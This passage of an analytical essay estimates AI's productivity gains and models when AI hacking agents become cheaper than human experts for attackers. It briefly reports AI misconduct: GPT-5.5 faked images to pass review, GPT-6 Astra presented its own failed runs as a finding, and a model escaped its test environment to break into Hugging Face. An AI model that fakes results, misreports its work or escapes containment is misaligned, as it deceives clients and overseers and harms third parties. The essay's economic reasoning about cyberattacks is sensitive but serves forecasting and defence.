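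Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a two-hour task would cost $300 without AI. With AI, it would cost $228 according to the developers' forecast and $357 according to the measured result, before any charge for the AI. Correcting the AI's work probably used up the time it saved, as it did for ALPAC's translators.

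The trial tested developers who knew their projects unusually well, using the tools of early 2025. METR started a second trial later that year. METR (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, explains that many developers now rely on AI so much that they refuse to work without it, so METR could not get a proper comparison group. The same problem had begun to appear in the first trial, where one participant recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, holding back tasks that felt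 too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more, because they were hard to package as tasks.

Such choices about which tasks to submit can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 60% on the other half. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only tasks of the first kind, the trial will measure 10%.

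Asking people directly avoids the refusals but brings back the errors of perception. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3, although METR's trial from around that time had measured a slowdown. METR's staff, who know about that gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. Participants forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027, but scoring this forecast will require a better measurement than another survey.

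### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has the closest thing to a published cost per accepted piece of work. Its 240 freelance projects range from data analysis and web games to architecture and video, so only some involve coding, and it excludes some kinds of coding, such as the server side of websites. The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

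The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap, making up only 1.2% of the total value. Common faults included poor quality, in 46% of the AI submissions, and missing parts, in 36%. Many of the agents tested already did well on programming benchmarks.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much AI lowers the total cost of the 240 projects if a buyer chooses the cheapest successful method for each. This calculation resembles the cost frontier of Erol and colleagues but leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking.

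The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much better results in July 2026. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the agents could spend up to $150 on each project with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $50 with the other models. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a 41.3% success rate for Fable 5.2. The table divides the spending limit by the success rate to get the maximum cost per accepted project. The last column adds 11.4 minutes of checking per attempt, the average in the original study, at an assumed $60 an hour. The $150 limit for Fable 5.2 is also assumed.

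| Model | Success rate | Highest cost per accepted project | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $794 | $975 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $602 | $740 |
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | $932 | $1,002 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $363 | $391 |

In July, all three models' highest possible cost, including checking, was above the freelancers' average of $633, so AI may or may not have been cheaper. By November, Fable 5.2's cost was below that average, provided the spending limit was similar. But if AI still succeeds mostly on the cheaper projects, it should be compared with a human price below $633.

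The comparison here also depends heavily on the human baseline. The freelancers averaged about $22 an hour. At the $100 an hour used for hacking experts, the average project would cost $2,890, and all four models would cost well below that.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the number of attempts per accepted project fell from 40 to about 2.4. Better models account for only part of that improvement, because the July tests also used a stronger scaffold, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it, for up to 24 hours per project.

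An AI reviewer helped the agents improve their work but could not replace the human judges. 新智元 reports that AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. A forecaster who trusted the AI judges would have put GPT-5.5's highest cost per accepted project at about $270 instead of $794. On one modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

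In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Staff would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

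The November test included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

A model that scores 65% may save much less than 65% of the labour. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking the AI's draft takes two. If the remaining 35% of the criteria make up 35% of the work, the employee finishes in 5.5 hours. If they are the hard ones and make up 80% of the work, the employee still needs ten hours, so the draft saves nothing. The saving can then appear quite suddenly, once a model's drafts need no correction. Epoch AI had already removed one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff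 now partly automate that step.

### Which record applies to attackers

Most forecasts of what AI could do in coding came true early, but forecasters often overestimated how much it would help. They generally underestimated how much people would use it, even where researchers struggled to measure a benefit. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Todd also reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by then, compared with the 4% that most forecasters expected.

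In coding, much of the gap between what AI can do and how much it helps comes from checking and integrating its work. An attacker can often skip both, because running an exploit shows whether it works and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. An agent can fool a client by faking a result, as GPT-5.5 did with its images, but a faked exploit won't give access to a locked server.

Suppose an agent costs $10 per attempt and an expert costs $300 per success. If an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, the agent is cheaper at any success rate above 3.3%. An employer who has to spend $50 checking each attempt needs a success rate above 20%. The same model could therefore become cheaper than an expert for attackers well before it does for the employer. Even if token prices fell to zero, the employer would need a success rate of nearly 17%.

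For break-ins, the benchmark record is probably the better guide, and it suggests that forecasts are more likely to be too late than too early. Both forecasts for Cybench, the only hacking test among these benchmarks, were too low. But success is obvious at only some stages of an attack. A thief who drains a smart contract can see the money arrive, while a spy who copies 10,000 documents still needs someone to find the few that matter, and a fraudster has to keep the victim's trust after the first click. The productivity record fits this later work better, because people still have to judge the agent's output and put it to use.

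Failure costs, which programmers mostly don't face, can cancel the attacker's advantage. If each failed attempt costs the attacker $50 in lost access, the agent in the example needs a success rate of about 17%, assuming the expert's $300 already includes such losses. That is nearly as high as the 20% the employer needs, so a defender who makes failures expensive can delay the crossover about as much as having to check the agent's work does in coding.

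## From lower cost to actual use by attackers

Attackers won't necessarily start using AI as soon as it becomes cheaper per success in a test. They need access to a capable model, the skill to set it up, a way to avoid defenders and the police, and a way to turn a breach into money. Tests leave out most of the costs and delays of meeting these needs.

### Access to capable models

Developers have kept some of their strongest hacking models away from most buyers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through the Project Glasswing programme. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, could attack well-protected systems without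 human help. OpenAI therefore tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new rules.

An attacker who can't use these models can wait for an open-weight model that performs as well. Lyptus Research estimated that open-weight models lag by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

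The newest evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. On three new cyber ranges, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

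The simplest way to use the lag is to add it to the crossover date. For the invented 20-hour task, the horizon method with constant risk and a 5.7-month doubling time gave March 2027. If that date depends on a closed model, a lag of 5.7 months moves it to September for attackers limited to open-weight models. A lag of 4 to 7 months puts it between July and October. A forecast that already uses open-weight success rates and prices shouldn't add the lag again.

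Lower prices can offset part of the delay. On The Last Ones, a run with the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as one with Opus. If the open-weight agent in the invented task costs $20 per attempt instead of $40, it needs a success rate of 1.7% to match the expert's cost per success, and the crossover comes in late July instead of September.

The lag also depends on how reliable the attacker needs the model to be. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was due for open-weight release by late July, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) The lag to a first success was therefore less than four months, but by then the best closed models were succeeding in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

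If a Kimi K3 run costs $85, the price of an Opus run, Kimi K3 would cost $850 per success, less than the $2,000 for an expert. That estimate rests on only one success in ten runs, so the true cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $34,000. Open-weight models may therefore have become cheaper per success than experts on this weakly defended network last summer, but the evidence is thin.

Open-weight models are still behind on harder networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest range. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out in early September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a comparable one would arrive between January and April 2027.

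Developers could lengthen the lag on purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Anthropic's June model, so the removal did not keep it far behind.

### What AI changes for a novice

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which AISI commissioned from RAND, measured how much chatbots helped people with limited hacking skills. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

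On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference, like most of the others, was not statistically significant.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Safeguards slowed down half of the participants with AI, who had requests refused.

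In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved them all for less than $20 in total. The operator provided no meaningful hacking knowledge in its instructions and had to step in only when a process got stuck. One model saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target, so starting from scratch might cost slightly more.

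That $20 would buy 12 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour, but few novices could hire an expert. Without an agent, they would have to work alone, which almost never succeeded on the harder challenges, or use attack code written by someone more skilled. An agent is therefore worth paying for if it costs a novice less than the breach is worth, even if an expert would be cheaper.

The time it takes to learn to use an agent also adds to the cost of an attack. Suppose a novice spends 30 hours learning and values that time at $20 an hour. Spread over ten successful attacks, the $600 adds $60 to each, which could easily be more than the tokens cost. RAND expects this barrier to fall rapidly, partly because chatbots can help people install the software.

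Novices also matter because each one who succeeds for the first time adds to the number of attackers. A gang that replaces its expert with an AI agent may save money but still attack the same number of companies as before.

### Defenders and the risk of arrest

Active defenders could hinder open-weight models more than closed ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the best closed models lead more in working reliably and efficiently through long operations than in basic security knowledge. An inefficient agent gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a 1 in 500 chance of detecting each command, an agent that needs 200 commands stays hidden 67% of the time, and one that needs 1,000 stays hidden 14% of the time. Open-weight models may therefore lag further behind closed ones on defended networks than they do on undefended ranges.

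An attacker also risks arrest, even when an attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid prison, and each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of imprisonment. That adds $50 to the cost of every attempt. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time then costs $1,200 per success instead of $200. For an expert who succeeds half the time, the same risk adds only $100 per success.

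Frequent retries therefore suit attackers whom the police can't reach. Someone in a country that doesn't prosecute attacks on foreigners can ignore the risk of arrest, and will probably adopt an unreliable agent earlier than someone who lives in the same country as the victims.

### Why attackers ignored most people

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, studied why so few internet users become victims when so many neglect basic security. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes mass attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Targeted attacks reach far fewer people, so they are profitable only if the victims are worth much more than average. Because wealth is highly concentrated, most people aren't worth targeting individually.

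Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, adds the cost of picking the wrong targets. Let d be the share of people from whom an attack would make money, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of attacking someone who yields nothing. Herley calls such a person a false positive. Attacking everyone is profitable if

d > C / (G + C)

If G is $2,000 and C is $100, at least 4.8% of people must be profitable targets for the attacker to break even. If AI lowers C to $1, the threshold falls to 0.05%. But if a person still has to spend $20 worth of time on each target, C is $21 and the threshold is about 1%. Cheaper tokens would barely lower it further, because nearly all of the remaining cost is human work.

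When attacking everyone isn't profitable, attackers must choose the most promising targets and stop when the next group would cost more than it brings in. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of people are profitable targets, the attacker goes after 82% of them. If only 1% are, finding them involves so many false positives that the attacker goes after 34% of them. A tenfold drop in profitable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

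If the cost of a failed attack in Herley's example fell elevenfold while the share of profitable targets stayed at 1%, the attacker would go after 82% of the profitable targets instead of 34%, and the number of victims would rise 2.4-fold. The share of the population attacked would rise nearly twelvefold, from 1.6% to about 19%. Most of the additional attacks would fail, so counting attempts would greatly overstate the rise in harm.

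Cheaper attempts also make attackers less likely to run out of money before they find a victim. Herley considers an attacker who has $10,000, pays $20 per attack and finds a victim once in 1,000 attacks on average. This attacker runs out of money before finding a victim about 60% of the time. At $1 per attack, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 20,000. Attackers could also afford the trial and error needed to learn which targets are profitable. Herley sees this learning as a serious obstacle when profitable targets are rare.

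Herley gives a similar explanation for why scammers tell absurd stories. Sending scam emails costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to laborious correspondence, so a scammer wants replies only from people who are likely to pay. An absurd story puts off everyone else. If an AI model handled the correspondence, unpromising replies would cost little, and the scammer could use a more believable story that attracts more people.

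Variety among targets has also protected them. In Herley's model, dividing the same profitable targets into 20 groups that each require a different attack reduces the number of victims by a factor of 17. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI to weaken this protection because agents can adapt to unusual systems that human attackers used to ignore.

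### Turning a breach into money

Criminals may steal millions of bank passwords, but to empty the accounts they need "mules", people who pass the stolen money on. Herley counts an attack as a failure if the thief gets the password but can't move the money irreversibly.

Attackers also need more than a software flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each, which would buy ten hours of an expert's time. But *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that an attacker would still have to bring Firefox users to a malicious website and then profit from what the attack stole.

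The table follows a hypothetical attack from test to payout. It assumes that defenders stop three-quarters of the agent's otherwise successful attempts and half of the expert's, that failures cost nothing extra, and that one in four breaches brings in money.

| | Agent | Expert | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per breach in a test | $100 | $2,000 | 0.05 |
| With active defenders | $400 | $4,000 | 0.10 |
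| With $1,000 of human work to extract money | $1,400 | $5,000 | 0.28 |
| Cost per breach that pays | $5,600 | $20,000 | 0.28 |

The agent is still cheaper, but its advantage has shrunk from twentyfold to less than fourfold. Even if tokens were free, the full cost would fall only from $5,600 to $4,000. A company from which an attacker could extract $2,000 looks worth attacking at the test price, but not at the full cost. Spies who want only the information can skip the last two steps, so test results may be a better guide to espionage than to crime.

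### Evidence of use in 2026

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, lists three intrusions in which AI did most or all of the work. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. In July 2026, a model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country.

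The Hugging Face case shows what a model can do outside a simulation, but no attacker had chosen to use the model. The other two cases involve espionage. A state that already employs experts may use AI to work faster or on more targets at once, so its use of AI doesn't show that AI was cheaper per success.

Calculating a cost per success from real intrusions requires records of the attacker's failures, but a victim sees only the attempts against its own systems. A company that hosts a model could calculate it more accurately, because it can count the tokens an attacker's account used across all targets. No company has such records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

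Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, just before the recent rise in attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported. In early autumn, Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, saw little public evidence that the model had changed much. He became less sure after "Black October", a burst of critical flaw disclosures and reported hacks. The timing of the rise is consistent with a short delay between access and use, but other models and tools also improved in those months.

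### How fast attackers might adopt AI

The argument for slow adoption is that attackers already have cheaper methods. In September, Sanabria (2026) observed in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals still made plenty of money from flaws known for years, and that attacks using previously unknown flaws had not increased. Criminals want easy money and avoid extra work unless forced to do it.

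A human expert's fee can be the wrong baseline for predicting when attackers will adopt AI. Suppose a simple automated tool costs $1 per target and works on the 2% of companies that never fixed an old flaw, for a cost of $50 per breach. A criminal who doesn't care which company they rob will ignore an AI agent that costs $100 per breach, even if an expert would cost $2,000. If more companies fix the flaw and only 0.5% still have it, the old tool costs $200 per breach, so the agent is cheaper. Better security would then raise the attacker's costs but also speed up the adoption of AI.

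Zhuo and colleagues reply that agents don't have to be expert hackers to be useful, as long as their failures are cheap. Sanabria agrees that criminals already use AI where it works well, for example to improve phishing messages and copy websites. He expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out an entire attack.

Attackers will probably adopt AI at different rates. Criminals who profit from old flaws have little reason to switch yet, while people who could never carry out an attack before have no old method to give up. A forecaster could estimate the adoption delay for each group separately and add it to the crossover date.

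### When defence gets cheaper too

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mantell and Stewart describe a spike in disclosed flaws after Mythos Preview, which suggests that AI was already finding flaws on a large scale.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws that an agent is equally likely to find, and defenders fix 15 of them. Finding one of the remaining five costs an attacker about four times as much. If the cost per success halves every five months, the repairs delay the crossover by ten months. In practice, the delay could be longer because the remaining flaws are probably harder to find. But to keep the attacker's cost from falling after that, defenders would have to halve the agent's success rate every five months.

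Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from repairs that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet sent to users. Publishing more repairs can therefore give attackers more information, and AI shortens the time they need to use it. An attack that costs $1,000 to develop is worth far less if users get the repair within a day than after a month.
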